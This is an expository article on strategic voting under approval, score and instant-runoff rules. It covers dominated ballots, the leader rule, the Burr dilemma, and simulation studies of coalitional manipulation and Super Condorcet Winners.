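Some approval ballots are poor choices whatever the polls show, because another ballot does at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. Such ballots are called dominated. Brams and Fishburn proved that a ballot is undominated if it includes all of the voter's favourites and none of the candidates the voter likes least. A voter who ranks four candidates a, b, c, d has 15 effectively different ballots, but only four meet this test: a alone, a and b, a and c, and a, b and c together.

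With three candidates, this leaves only the two sincere ballots described earlier, which approve either the favourite alone or both the favourite and the middle candidate. Brams and Fishburn proved that undominated ballots are also sincere with more than three candidates, provided the voter sorts the candidates into at most three levels of preference.

If a voter sees every candidate as simply acceptable or unacceptable, the only undominated ballot is to approve all the acceptable ones, and it is best however other people vote. If all voters are like this, approval voting also elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. A voter who approves A and not B prefers A to B, and one who treats them alike is indifferent, so A's lead over B in approvals equals A's lead in a head-to-head vote. But people who find two candidates acceptable usually still prefer one of them, and they then have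 to decide whether to approve both or only the one they prefer.

With four levels of liking, a voter's best ballot can be insincere. In Brams and Fishburn's example, every other voter puts a and b in one class and c and d in the other, so a and b have equal totals, and so do c and d. The remaining voter ranks them a, b, c, d and does not know which pair is ahead. Approving a and c elects a if a and b lead, and c rather than d if c and d lead. No sincere ballot ensures both results. This example violates Weber's assumption about close races, because b is a rival only to a, and c only to d. Under that assumption, a voter draws a line across their ranking and approves everyone above it.

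### Why strategic scores go to the extremes

The same reasoning applies to each point under score voting on a scale of 0 to 10. In a large electorate, forecasts of the totals may be wrong by thousands of points, while one ballot changes a candidate's total by at most 10. The tenth point given to a candidate is therefore about as likely to change the result as the first. If one point for B helps the voter, ten points help about ten times as much, and if one point does harm, B should get none. So the best score for B is either 10 or 0, and the voter can choose between them with the same sum used to decide whether to approve B under approval voting.

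Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, proved a general version for additive rules, under which voters give candidates points and the highest total wins. They call a ballot extremal if it differs from an abstention and is not a mixture of other permitted ballots. Scores of 10, 5, 0 are a mixture because they are the average of 10, 10, 0 and 10, 0, 0. The extremal ballots under score voting contain only 10s and 0s, so they are approval ballots multiplied by ten. Two rules with the same extremal ballots, apart from scale, are strategically equivalent in large elections, so if everyone votes strategically, eleven grades produce the same possible outcomes as two. An earlier version of the work, *Overstating*, gives this as a reason why real electoral systems rarely let voters express how strongly they feel.

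An honest moderate score therefore reduces the voter's expected benefit. The table shows the expected benefit of three ballots for the voter in Weber's example, who gives A 10 and C 0 on each. It uses the formula's units, with a full score counting as one vote.

| Score for B | Near-tie most likely between A and B | Near-tie most likely between B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
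| 10 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

In both cases a voter who honestly gives B a 5 loses 1.5 units, or 27% of the best ballot's value. In a race between A and B, a ballot that scores them 10 and 5 has half the weight of one that scores them 10 and 0. This is one form of the disadvantage that FairVote predicts for less informed voters. They can also be at a disadvantage under approval voting, which has no middle grade, so a voter who guesses wrong loses the full 3 units. A voter with no idea which race is more likely loses nothing on average by giving B a 5.

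The equivalence does not hold in small electorates, where a voter may know the totals closely enough to benefit from giving a middle grade. Suppose a committee member prefers A to B and B to C, and believes the other members' scores are equally likely to total A 20, B 24, C 5 or A 5, B 20, C 23. The member gives A 10 and C 0. Giving B 0 elects A in the first case but C in the second, and giving B 10 elects B in both. Giving B 5 elects A in the first case, by 30 to 29, and B in the second, by 25 to 23. Even so, according to *Overstating*, adding grades barely changes which candidates can win a small election.

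### The leader rule

Laslier (2009), in *The Leader Rule*, named and justified the strategy of setting the approval cutoff next to the expected winner. The voter approves everyone they prefer to the leader, and approves the leader only if they prefer the leader to the expected runner-up. The blogger eigentaylor, in *The Leader Rule in Approval Voting*, reports that Rob LeGrand independently devised the same strategy in 2002. The post applies it to the American presidential election of 2000, treated as a national popular vote. A voter who ranked Bush first and Gore second would approve only Bush. One who ranked Nader first and Gore second would approve both, whether Bush or Gore was ahead. Bullet voting, or approving only one candidate, suits many supporters of the front-runners, but people whose favourite is trailing do better by also approving someone else. This counts against FairVote's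 prediction that campaigns in general will teach their supporters to bullet vote.

*Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* (Laslier, 2006) sets out the underlying model. Voters know roughly what share of approvals each candidate will get, but every vote has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded, so an upset is possible. For the third-placed candidate to tie with the leader, errors must bring the leader down to that candidate's level. For the same candidate to tie with the runner-up for first place, the leader, who starts with the most votes, must fall even further. As the electorate grows, the second kind of tie becomes negligibly likely compared with the first. A voter can therefore decide whom to approve by comparing every other candidate with the leader, and the leader with the runner-up, without considering how strong these preferences are.

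Laslier then asked what happens when everyone votes this way and the forecast comes true, which game theorists call an equilibrium. Let X be the leader and Y the runner-up. Every voter approves exactly one of them, so their shares add up to 100% and X, who is ahead, has more than half. Y and everyone behind Y therefore each have less than half. A voter approves one of these candidates exactly when they prefer that candidate to X, so X would beat each of them one-on-one and is the Condorcet winner. Laslier also proved that if a Condorcet winner exists and has a single strongest opponent, there is only one equilibrium, and the Condorcet winner wins it.

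This improves on an older result by Fishburn and Brams. *Approval voting, Condorcet's principle, and runoff elections* showed that approval voting is the only system without rankings that can always elect a Condorcet winner when voters cast sincere, undominated ballots. But as Laslier notes, such ballots can also elect many other candidates. The leader rule selects among them.

The theorem requires a large electorate in which everyone votes strategically, nobody is indifferent between two candidates, and people care only about who wins, not about sending a message. All voters must share a correct forecast of the top two, with no ties for those places. The assumption that errors are independent is the least realistic, because when a forecast is wrong in a real election, it is usually wrong about many voters in the same direction. Laslier acknowledges that errors would be correlated if the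 uncertainty were about who votes. And if there is no Condorcet winner, there is no stable result without ties, because whoever the polls show ahead will lose to a candidate whom a majority prefers.

### When the polls mislead

A wrong forecast need not do lasting damage. If the candidate forecast to lead is not the Condorcet winner, a majority of voters prefer the Condorcet winner to that candidate and will approve the Condorcet winner, even if the polls place the Condorcet winner last. Another candidate may get more approvals, but with three candidates the Condorcet winner always leads after voters have adjusted to accurate polls at most twice.

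With four candidates, the adjustment can go on for ever. LeGrand's example, which eigentaylor presents, has 100 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 21 | B, C, A, D |
| 17 | A, D, C, B |
| 13 | D, B, C, A |
| 18 | C, B, A, D |
| 14 | D, C, A, B |
| 17 | A, B, D, C |

B is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 52 to 48, C by 51 to 49 and D by 56 to 44. Suppose the first poll wrongly shows D leading and B second, and everyone follows the leader rule from then on.

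| Leader in the latest poll (B second) | A | B | C | D | New leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 73 | 56 | 39 | 44 | A |
| A | 48 | 52 | 66 | 27 | C |
| C | 34 | 51 | 49 | 61 | D |

After three polls D is back in front and the cycle begins again. B has majority approval every time but never leads. A majority always prefers the winner to the candidate who had been expected to win, which is why Eigentaylor does not regard this as a failure. But whether A, C or D takes office depends on when the last poll appeared.

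Polls can do more direct harm when the two camps believe different polls. In the earlier 100-voter example, suppose all voters think C leads, but the L camp thinks L is second and the R camp thinks R is second. Both camps then approve only their favourite, and L wins with 40 approvals although 60 voters prefer C to L.

### Whether several honest ballots invite strategy

In 1984 the political scientist Richard Niemi objected that approval voting gives voters more than one sincere ballot and so "almost begs the voter to think and behave strategically" (quoted in Laslier). His examples showed that voters often have no ballot that is best in all circumstances. Laslier replies that in a large election the strategic ballot is sincere and easy to find, since the voter needs to know only which two candidates lead.

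Lehtinen, who has studied approval voting with computer simulations, distinguishes strategic behavior from strategic voting. A voter who moves the line between approved and unapproved candidates in response to a poll is behaving strategically. On a common definition, this counts as strategic voting only if the voter approves one candidate while leaving out another they like better. Niemi was right that approval voting encourages strategic behavior, but Laslier's theorem is about strategic voting in this narrower sense.

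The objection is still partly right, because strategic approvals don't show whom people actually approve of. A voter who dislikes both front-runners should still approve the less bad one, and a voter who would be happy with any of three candidates may have reason to approve only one. So if 60% of voters approve the winner, that doesn't mean 60% are satisfied.

### The Burr dilemma

Jack Nagel's *The Burr Dilemma in Approval Voting* (2007) describes a conflict between two candidates who appeal to the same voters. Both candidates gain if all these voters approve both of them, but the best they can then achieve is a tie. Each therefore has a reason to ask some supporters to withhold approval from the other. If both succeed, a third candidate may beat them. Nagel compares this to a game of chicken, in which each side hopes the other will give way. Smith and Smith, who advocate score voting, quote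 his argument at length.

In an example from *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993), two allied candidates, P and Q, are each the favourite of 30% of voters. These voters value their favourite at 10, the ally at 9 and the opponent, O, at 0. The other 40% of voters support O. If all the allied voters approve both P and Q, the two tie at 60%. If more than two thirds of each allied camp approve only their favourite, P and Q both fall below 40% and O wins.

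Nagel took the name from the presidential election of 1800, when each elector cast two votes of equal weight. Thomas Jefferson and his running mate Aaron Burr received 73 each, and the House of Representatives had to choose between them. Their opponents avoided a tie because one elector voted for John Jay instead of Charles Pinckney, which left John Adams with 65 votes and Pinckney with 64. Smith and Smith object that the Republicans did not retaliate against each other and that Jefferson and Burr both finished ahead of Adams. *Approval voting in the first four USA presidential elections 1788-1800* adds that electors could support no more than two candidates, so the system was not quite approval voting. The election therefore shows why allies might be tempted to withhold votes, but it is not a case in which they lost by doing so. Smith and Smith do accept that the dilemma could plausibly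 have changed the result in Portugal in 1986 under approval voting.

Myerson and Weber's example, as Weber explains, has three equilibria under approval voting. In one, P is the expected winner and O the main challenger. P's supporters approve only P, Q's supporters approve both Q and its ally P, and P wins with 60% to O's 40% and Q's 30%. Another is the same with P and Q exchanged. In these two equilibria, once a poll shows which ally is ahead, the other ally's supporters should approve both.

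In the remaining equilibrium, a third of each allied camp approves both P and Q, and all three candidates get about 40%, so O has a real chance of winning. Voters think a near-tie between P and Q is nine times as likely as one between either of them and O. This balances the small loss from getting the wrong ally against the large loss from getting O, so allied voters are indifferent between approving one ally and approving both. Plurality voting is worse in this example, since it has an equilibrium in which O is the only likely winner, but approval voting does not remove the danger. The dilemma is most serious when polls cannot show which ally is ahead, and Laslier's theorem does not cover ties of this kind.

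Other theoretical work is more favourable to approval voting, but it concerns a milder conflict. *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation*, by Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer, considers a majority split by imperfect information about which of two candidates is better. It finds that expected welfare is strictly higher under approval voting than under plurality, because some voters approve both candidates, which helps the majority both pool its information and defeat the minority. *One Person Many Votes* (2008) finds that approval voting still works well when some voters have genuinely opposed preferences, as long as there are not too many of them. By contrast, Nagel's two candidates each want the office, and both have a reason to make their supporters' preferences more opposed.

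Smith and Smith also suggest that score voting would soften the dilemma, because a voter could give one ally 99 and the other 97. But that ballot would have only 2/99 of its possible weight in a contest between the two allies. A strategic voter who expected that contest to be close would cut the second ally to 0, as Nuñez and Laslier's theorem implies. Score voting would therefore soften the dilemma only if enough voters chose not to exaggerate.

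### Equilibria that elect the wrong candidate

De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier (2006), in *Approval Voting: Three Examples*, constructed elections in which strategic approval voting fails to elect the Condorcet winner. In one of them, three voters value four candidates as follows:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

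Z would beat each of the others by two votes to one. But if the voters discard their dominated ballots, and keep discarding any that become dominated as a result, each ends up approving only their favourite. Nobody votes for Z, and a lottery decides between W, X and Y. This counts less against approval voting than it seems to, because the lottery is worth about 3.7 to every voter and Z only 3.

A different example does involve a serious loss. One voter approves their first and third choices but not their second, and the other two voters each choose at random between two ballots. The Condorcet winner has a 1 in 64 chance of winning, while the Condorcet loser has a 31 in 64 chance. The three voters' expected total value is about 1,061, compared with 1,902 if the Condorcet winner took office. Under plurality voting, with the same preferences and the same standard for a stable equilibrium, the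 Condorcet winner is certain to win. The bad equilibrium under approval voting persists when the voters' preferences change slightly.

Laslier co-wrote this paper and also proved the leader-rule theorem. The results are compatible because they make different assumptions about uncertainty. In the large-electorate model, some close races are vastly more likely than others, so voters can ignore the rest. In the three-voter example, several ties are likely at once. De Sinopoli and his co-authors extend the example to any odd number of voters by adding pairs of voters whose ballots cancel out exactly, which keeps all four candidates close together. Public elections are rarely balanced so precisely. The examples disprove any claim that strategic approval voting must be sincere or must elect the Condorcet winner, but they give little reason to expect this particular failure in large elections.

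### What later-no-harm leaves open

Under IRV, allied candidates can ask each other's supporters for second preferences without the risk that Nagel describes. A voter's second choice counts only after the first has been eliminated, so ranking Burr second cannot hurt Jefferson. Approval voting lacks this protection because every approval counts immediately.

Instant-runoff voting protects a voter's first choice by delaying the second, but the delay may also prevent the second from ever counting. Brams mentions, as an attraction of transferable votes, that a ballot can still count towards lower choices if it does not help elect the first. This happens only if the first choice drops out while the lower ones are still in the race. *Phenomenon like "Burr Dilemma" for IRV (instant runoff voting)* gives an imaginary election with 59 voters. Twenty rank Hamilton, Jefferson, Burr; ten rank Jefferson,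 Hamilton, Burr; and 29 rank Burr, Jefferson, Hamilton. Jefferson drops out first, so the Burr voters' second choice never counts, and Hamilton beats Burr by 30 to 29.

The Burr voters prefer Jefferson to Hamilton, and Jefferson would beat Hamilton by 39 to 20, but Burr stays in until the end, so officials never read their second choices. If ten of them rank Jefferson first instead, Burr drops out with 19 votes and Jefferson wins. Later-no-harm does not help these voters, because the harm comes from ranking Burr first.

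Smith and Smith argue that cases like this are more common than Burr dilemmas. They list three elections that would have gone wrong under IRV (France in 2007, Peru in 2006 and Chile in 1970) and only one that would have gone wrong under approval voting (Portugal in 1986). These are reconstructions of elections held under other rules, and Smith and Smith concede that there are too few for statistical significance. Under approval voting, the ten voters could have supported Jefferson without abandoning Burr, although their approvals might then have helped Jefferson defeat him.

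## Simulations of how often a group of voters could change the winner

Smith and Smith could list only four elections, too few to show which rule goes wrong more often. Researchers can use computers to simulate thousands of elections in which they know every voter's preferences. They test each one for coalitional manipulation, which is possible when a group of voters could get a winner they all prefer by voting strategically. The CM rate is the share of elections in which this is possible.

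In simulations, IRV consistently has a much lower CM rate than approval or score voting. This is mainly because groups rarely have an opportunity to gain from strategic voting under IRV. The difficulty of using those opportunities contributes much less. The size of the gap also depends on which approval and score ballots researchers count as sincere.

### How the test works

Suppose candidate W wins when everyone votes sincerely. For each other candidate X, the simulation checks whether the voters who prefer X to W could elect X by changing their ballots while everyone else still votes sincerely. The election is manipulable if this is possible for at least one X, and resistant otherwise.

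Approval and score voting need only one recount for each candidate X, with the whole coalition giving X the maximum score and every other candidate zero. IRV takes more work. The program Green-Armytage wrote for *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (2013) goes through every order of elimination in which X wins (120 in a six-candidate race) and checks round by round whether the coalition could produce it.

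Under all three rules, a majority that prefers another candidate to the winner can always elect that candidate by coordinating its votes. An election can be resistant only if no such majority exists, so every centre squeeze counts as manipulable. IRV's coalitional manipulation (CM) rate therefore already includes every election in which IRV fails to elect a Condorcet winner.

### Elections built from opinion surveys

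Green-Armytage took some of his voters from the American National Election Studies, which ask people to rate politicians from 0 to 100. He used 21,474 responses from 1968 to 2008 and took the ratings to be honest. He treated every set of three to six politicians in the same year's survey as an imaginary election, which gave him 931 contests with three candidates and 1,764 with six. For approval voting, he assumed a sincere voter approves every candidate they rate above their own average rating. For score voting, he stretched each voter's ratings to fill the scale.

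| Candidates | IRV | Maximin | Plurality | Approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1% | 28.0% | 28.9% | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| 4 | 7.9% | 41.3% | 50.5% | 78.6% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 13.2% | 50.6% | 62.3% | 85.9% | 89.1% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 56.8% | 69.6% | 88.2% | 92.8% |

Maximin, which judges candidates by their worst one-on-one result, always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. In these simulations, a group of voters could change the winner less often under maximin than under approval or score voting, but much more often than under IRV.

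Green-Armytage also tested compromising and burying separately. In the compromising test, the coalition raises X to the top without moving W. In the burying test, it lowers W to the bottom without moving X. Some elections are vulnerable to both strategies, so they count towards both rates.

| Rule | Compromising, 3 candidates | Compromising, 6 candidates | Burying, 3 candidates | Burying, 6 candidates |
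|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 2.0% | 13.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximin | 0.8% | 5.9% | 20.9% | 32.8% |
| Approval | 21.9% | 55.4% | 49.5% | 82.7% |
| Score | 21.6% | 64.2% | 44.8% | 87.3% |

These figures support FairVote's statements that IRV is immune to burying and rarely open to compromising, at least when there are few candidates. But compromising under IRV can mean putting another candidate above one's favourite, which voters never need to do under approval or score voting.

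Green-Armytage worries about burying partly because nobody has much experience of it. Plurality, runoffs and IRV give voters no reason to bury, so a country that adopted a rule with frequent burying incentives would be entering what he calls "somewhat unknown territory". Compromising is familiar from plurality elections, where he thinks it helps to keep two parties dominant.

*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) runs the same test on a much larger source, the Politbarometer, a roughly monthly German survey in which people rate politicians. From 610 surveys between 1977 and 2008, the paper builds 126,637 elections, one for each set of three politicians in the same survey. It also measures efficiency, the share of elections in which sincere voting elects the candidate with the highest total rating. This measure counts a near miss as a failure,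 unlike the "voter satisfaction efficiency" that other simulations use.

| Rule | Resistant elections | Efficiency with sincere voting |
|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 100% | 51.8% |
| IRV | 98.0% | 94.5% |
| Condorcet-IRV | 98.0% | 95.2% |
| Maximin | 84.6% | 95.2% |
| Plurality | 77.5% | 90.3% |
| Approval | 71.9% | 95.4% |
| Score, ratings stretched to fill the scale | 70.3% | 95.5% |
| Score, ratings as given | 18.1% | 100% |

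Apart from random ballot, plurality and unstretched score voting, these rules differ in efficiency by only about one percentage point, but IRV's resistance is 26 points higher than approval voting's. Efficiency is perfect in the last row only because the researchers define the best candidate as the one with the highest total rating. Resistance is so low in that row because many people use only part of the scale. On a scale of 0 to 10, someone who rates three politicians 6, 5 and 4 can gain influence by stretching those ratings to 10, 5 and 0, which counts as strategic voting in the test.

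A CM rate includes both elections in which a coalition could improve the result and elections in which it could make it worse, but the table can be used to estimate the split roughly. Approval voting elects the best-rated candidate in 95.4% of elections and is resistant in 71.9%. Even if the best-rated candidate won every resistant election, a coalition could still replace the best-rated candidate in at least 23.5% of all elections. These make up more than four fifths of the elections that are manipulable under approval voting, so manipulation would usually make the result worse unless opposing voters respond.

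Condorcet-IRV elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the IRV winner. In *Towards Less Manipulable Voting Systems*, Durand (2015) proved that adding a preliminary check of this kind reduces the manipulability of almost every classical rule. Green-Armytage and his co-authors proved that with three candidates the check leaves IRV's CM rate unchanged. It can still change who benefits from manipulation. In the earlier election with L, C and R, IRV elects L, but the R voters can elect C by compromising. Condorcet-IRV elects C, but if all 40 L voters bury C below R, R beats C by 75 to 25, no Condorcet winner remains, and the IRV count elects L. The election is manipulable under both rules, but manipulation elects the Condorcet winner under IRV and defeats that candidate under Condorcet-IRV.

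The German elections provide less evidence than their number suggests, because a survey covering eleven politicians, the median number, yields 165 elections among largely the same respondents. However, the resistance scores for 54 rules based on the German data have a correlation of 0.99 with those based on the American survey. Green-Armytage and colleagues stress that resistance concerns only whether manipulation is logically possible. They call how often it would happen "a different and substantially more difficult question".

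### Ballots from American elections and film ratings

Most of the politicians in these surveys never ran against each other. Researchers have tested 162 American IRV elections using ballots collected by FairVote. These elections had 3 to 11 candidates and 1,560 to 299,107 voters. Researchers have also used ratings from Netflix, whose customers gave films one to five stars. For each number of candidates, a program started with the most-rated film and kept adding the one that shared the most raters with those already chosen. The chosen films became the candidates in one contest, and the program then began again with the remaining films. It stopped when fewer than 1,000 customers had rated every film in a set. This produced 2,243 contests.

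Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, reports that IRV resists manipulation by coalitions in 96.3% of the American elections and 95.9% of the film contests. In simulations on the same data, a coalition could manipulate approval and score voting in more than about 59% of the American elections and 93% of the film contests. The rates differ between the datasets partly because 37% of the American elections have a candidate whom more than half of voters rank first, compared with 5% of the film contests. No coalition can defeat such a candidate under IRV, but one sometimes can under approval or score voting if enough of the majority also support somebody else.

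The simulations also counted how many losing candidates a coalition could elect. In film contests with eleven candidates, the average was about 0.3 under IRV. Under approval and score voting, some coalition could elect almost any losing film.

A "power index" measures how much strategic voters outweigh sincere ones. For each candidate X, it divides the number of voters who prefer the sincere winner to X by the smallest number of strategists who could elect X when those voters vote sincerely. The index is the highest of these ratios. In the election with L, C and R under approval voting, 60 voters prefer C, the sincere winner, to L. Their sincere ballots give C and R only 35 approvals each, so 36 people who approve only L can elect L. The index is 60/36, or about 1.7. Under IRV, it is just under 1 in the same election.

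Across the two datasets, the average index was between 1.00 and 1.15 for IRV and closely related rules, and higher for every other rule. STAR voting, which holds a runoff between the two highest-scoring candidates, had the highest value, 5.93. These values are based on the assumption that sincere voters never respond.

Another calculation assumed that whenever coalitions could change the result, the worst candidate they could elect won. On a scale where electing the best candidate is a 0% loss and electing the worst is a 100% loss, the average loss under IRV and its relatives was 2% or less, lower than under any other rule. This average includes the roughly 96% of elections in which no coalition could change the result under IRV, so losses could still be large in the few that remain.

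Neither dataset is a perfect record of opinion. American IRV ballots often list only a few names, typically up to three, and the simulations filled in the missing ranks at random, 62 times for each election. Voters' real views about the candidates they left out are probably not random. Some voters may also have compromised, in which case they are counted as sincere supporters of a front-runner, and that candidate looks safer than they were. The approval ballots are even more speculative, because the simulations inferred them from the rankings by assigning points to each rank and assuming that voters approve every candidate who reaches the middle of the points scale.

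The Netflix ratings avoid some of these problems. Customers were not trying to influence an election, and honest ratings helped the company recommend films they would like. But people may not divide over films the way they do over politicians.

### The Super Condorcet Winner

Durand attributes IRV's low CM rate to a type of candidate he calls a Super Condorcet Winner. A candidate W is one if, in every group of two or more candidates that includes W, more than an equal share of voters prefer W to everyone else in the group. W needs more than half of the voters against each single rival, more than a third in any group of three, more than a quarter in any group of four, and so on. An ordinary Condorcet winner only has to beat each rival one-on-one. In the election with L, C and R, C is a Condorcet winner but not a Super Condorcet Winner, because only 25 of the 100 voters rank C first, which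 is less than a third.

Under IRV, no coalition can replace a Super Condorcet Winner with a candidate whom all its members prefer. Suppose W is a Super Condorcet Winner and a coalition of voters who prefer X to W tries to elect X. For X to win, W must be eliminated in some round while X is still in the race. If k candidates remain in that round, then by definition more than 1/k of all voters sincerely prefer W to every other remaining candidate. None of these voters belongs to the coalition, so they vote sincerely and their ballots all count for W. W therefore has more than the average number of votes and cannot be last. Since this holds in every round where X remains, the coalition cannot elect X.

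Green-Armytage had already proved that under IRV no coalition can defeat a Condorcet winner who has more than a third of the first choices. With three candidates, such a winner is the same as a Super Condorcet Winner.

*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) gives an example with 11 voters in which the winner only just qualifies.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
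|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | B | A | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A has 4 of the 11 first places, slightly more than a third, and beats B by 6 to 5 and C by 9 to 2 head to head. Under IRV, C drops out first, both C ballots pass to A, and A wins by 6 to 5.

The five B voters would like to prevent this. B would lose a final against A, so they have to eliminate A in the first round. Even if a tie for last place went against A, that would require at least four votes each for B and C, eight in total, and only seven voters do not rank A first. If one B voter switches to C, the count is A 4, B 4, C 3, and C is still eliminated. If two switch, the count is A 4, C 4, B 3, so B is eliminated and A beats C by 7 to 4. The two C voters cannot eliminate A either, because nobody outside their group will move votes from B to C. Under plurality, B would win the sincere vote with five votes, and the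 two C voters could elect A by voting for A instead.

Durand found a Super Condorcet Winner in 96.2% of the American cases and 94.1% of the film cases. Cases with such a winner account for more than 99% of the American cases in which IRV is resistant and 98% of the resistant film cases. Super Condorcet Winners are common because they need only exceed an equal share of first places in every group of candidates, and a candidate who is slightly more popular than the rest across the board will usually do that. Almost every case in both datasets has a Condorcet winner, and only about 4% to 5% have one who is not a Super Condorcet Winner.

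### How much of a lead each rule needs

Durand also asked how far ahead a candidate must be before each rule becomes resistant to manipulation. In his model, a share of voters hold the same ranking, with that candidate at the top, and each remaining voter's ranking is drawn at random. As the electorate grows, each rule develops a sharp threshold, so that almost every election is manipulable when the share is below it and almost none is when the share is above it.

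Plurality with five candidates shows where a threshold comes from. If 20% of voters share the common ranking, candidate 1 gets their votes plus a fifth of the other 80%, for a total of 36%. Half of the other 80% prefer any given rival to candidate 1, so that rival can win with 40% if they all vote for it. If 25% of voters share the ranking, candidate 1 gets 40% and a rival can get only 37.5%. The threshold is 3/13, or about 23%.

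In every round of IRV, candidate 1 has the votes of the common group plus an equal share of the other votes. This total is more than an equal share of all votes, however small the common group is. In a large electorate, candidate 1 is therefore almost certain to be a Super Condorcet Winner, so IRV's threshold is zero.

The 2026 paper extends the analysis to all standard ranked rules. The table gives the share of voters who must hold the common ranking before a rule becomes resistant.

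| Rule | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plurality with a two-candidate runoff | 0% | 9.1% | 14.9% |
| Maximin | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Plurality | 14.3% | 23.1% | 28.6% |
| Borda | 25.0% | 50.0% | 72.7% |

The model is crude, but with five candidates it puts most rules in nearly the same order as the American and film data do. In the film contests, IRV's CM rate stays below 12% with 3 to 11 candidates. The paper gives no thresholds for approval or score voting because the model produces only rankings, which do not determine how many candidates a voter approves or what scores they give.

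This model also favours IRV. Its strongest candidate has the most first-choice votes, so a centre squeeze cannot occur in the typical election.

At the other extreme, voters have no common ranking and each voter's ranking is random. Researchers call this model "impartial culture", and many regard it as a worst case because it makes every large election nearly a tie. De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026) proved in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* that in large electorates of this kind, IRV is almost always manipulable when there is no Super Condorcet Winner. They calculated that its CM rate approaches 17% with three candidates, 50% with five, 88% with ten and 96% with fourteen. For a two-candidate runoff, the rate approaches 100% with four or more candidates. In Green-Armytage's simulations with 999 random voters, approval, score and plurality voting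 were manipulable practically every time, even with three candidates.

IRV therefore loses most of its protection when many evenly matched candidates stand. It also does so, but more slowly, in a less artificial model where voters and candidates hold positions on four issues. Green-Armytage used this model to test a simple strategy in which the coalition puts X first and W last. The strategy succeeded under IRV in 21% of elections with 10 candidates, 50% with 20 and 72% with 30, compared with 95% or more under approval and score voting.

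### Few openings or hard ones?

The proof that finding a strategic vote under IRV is NP-complete gave reformers a reason to think that difficulty protects the rule. The American ballots can be used to compare this protection with the protection that comes from having few elections a coalition could change. A "complexity index" records the share of manipulable elections in which two simple approaches both fail. In one, everyone in the coalition casts the same ballot. In the other, everyone puts X first and W last and leaves the other candidates in their sincere order. The index is above 75% for IRV. It is necessarily 0% for approval and score voting, because the same simple ballot is always best for every member of the coalition.

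Green-Armytage's results suggest that opportunities to manipulate IRV are easier to exploit. Ranking X first and W last succeeded in 60% of the manipulable IRV elections from the American survey, and in an average of 67% across his three data sources. He suggests that many of the rest require pushover votes. The American ballots are weak evidence, because a CM rate of just under 4% means that only about six of the 162 elections were manipulable.

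The comparison with approval voting barely changes whichever figure is nearer the truth. In the American elections, a coalition with unlimited skill could change just under 4% of IRV results, and one limited to the simple approaches could change about 1%. Under approval voting, either coalition could change more than about 59%. The gap of roughly 55 points or more therefore exists mainly because few IRV results can be changed at all. The difficulty of working out a strategy accounts for at most four points of it.

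Because groups of voters rarely have an opportunity to change the winner by voting strategically under IRV, its record is more secure than it would be if it rested on the complexity proof alone. Better software cannot create these opportunities. But the record also depends more on the kind of contest, because the opportunities are rare only when most elections have a Super Condorcet Winner.

### What the test leaves out

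The coalition in these simulations knows every ballot, coordinates perfectly and takes no risk. No real group is in that position on election day. De Panafieu and colleagues therefore suggest reading the CM rate as a measure of regret after the event rather than as a forecast of strategic voting. It measures how often some group would discover, if officials published all the ballots, that it could have got a result it preferred. A rule can have a high CM rate even if voters have little to act on before the election.

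The test also stops after one move. Under approval voting it records that the L voters can unseat C, but not that six R voters can restore C by approving both R and C. Green-Armytage points out that whenever a Condorcet winner exists, approval and score voting have at least one set of ballots that no coalition can profitably change: everyone gives the Condorcet winner the maximum and all other candidates nothing. He calls these ballots "rather artificial", and few people would vote like that. A high CM rate therefore means that the sincere ballots, as the researchers define them, are usually not stable. Approval elections can still have a stable outcome, and nearly all the elections in the datasets do, because they have a Condorcet winner.

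Under approval and score voting, that definition can decide the result of the test. Green-Armytage and his co-authors acknowledge that specialists disagree about what it means to disapprove of a candidate sincerely. They assumed that a sincere voter approves every candidate who is at least average for that voter, because this rule seemed as straightforward as any.

In the 11-voter election, such choices determine whether a group of voters can change the winner, even though the voters' preferences stay the same. If every voter sincerely approves two candidates, A wins with 11 approvals. Even if the five B voters all stop approving A, A and C have six approvals each and B has five, so the election is resistant. If every voter sincerely approves only a favourite, B wins with five approvals, and the six voters who prefer A to B can elect A by all approving A.

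Under score voting, whether a group can change the winner can depend on how voters rate their second choices. Suppose everyone gives 10 to their first choice and 0 to their last. If second choices get 4, the B voters can lower A's rating to 0 and B wins by 50 points to 48. If second choices get 6, A still wins by 52 to 50. The German results show a similar effect on a large scale. Stretching the ratings to use the full range raised score voting's resistance from 18% to 70%.

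Whether "manipulation" is the right word for approval voting is also debatable. With three candidates, putting X at the top and W at the bottom never requires an approval ballot that is insincere in Brams and Fishburn's sense. A voter who ranks X, W, Y stops approving W and approves only X. A voter who ranks Y, X, W approves X as well as Y. This simple strategy was enough in at least 99% of the cases in which Green-Armytage found approval voting manipulable. So in almost all of the 58% of his three-candidate elections where approval voting was manipulable, voters could gain by switching from one sincere ballot to another. Under IRV, though, any change to these voters' rankings counts as insincere.

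Under approval voting, a coalition can change the winner without lying, by switching from one sincere ballot to another. People who object to strategic voting because it is dishonest therefore have little reason to mind approval voting's score on this test. Those who object because the result may depend on which camp has better information or organisation have more reason to be concerned.

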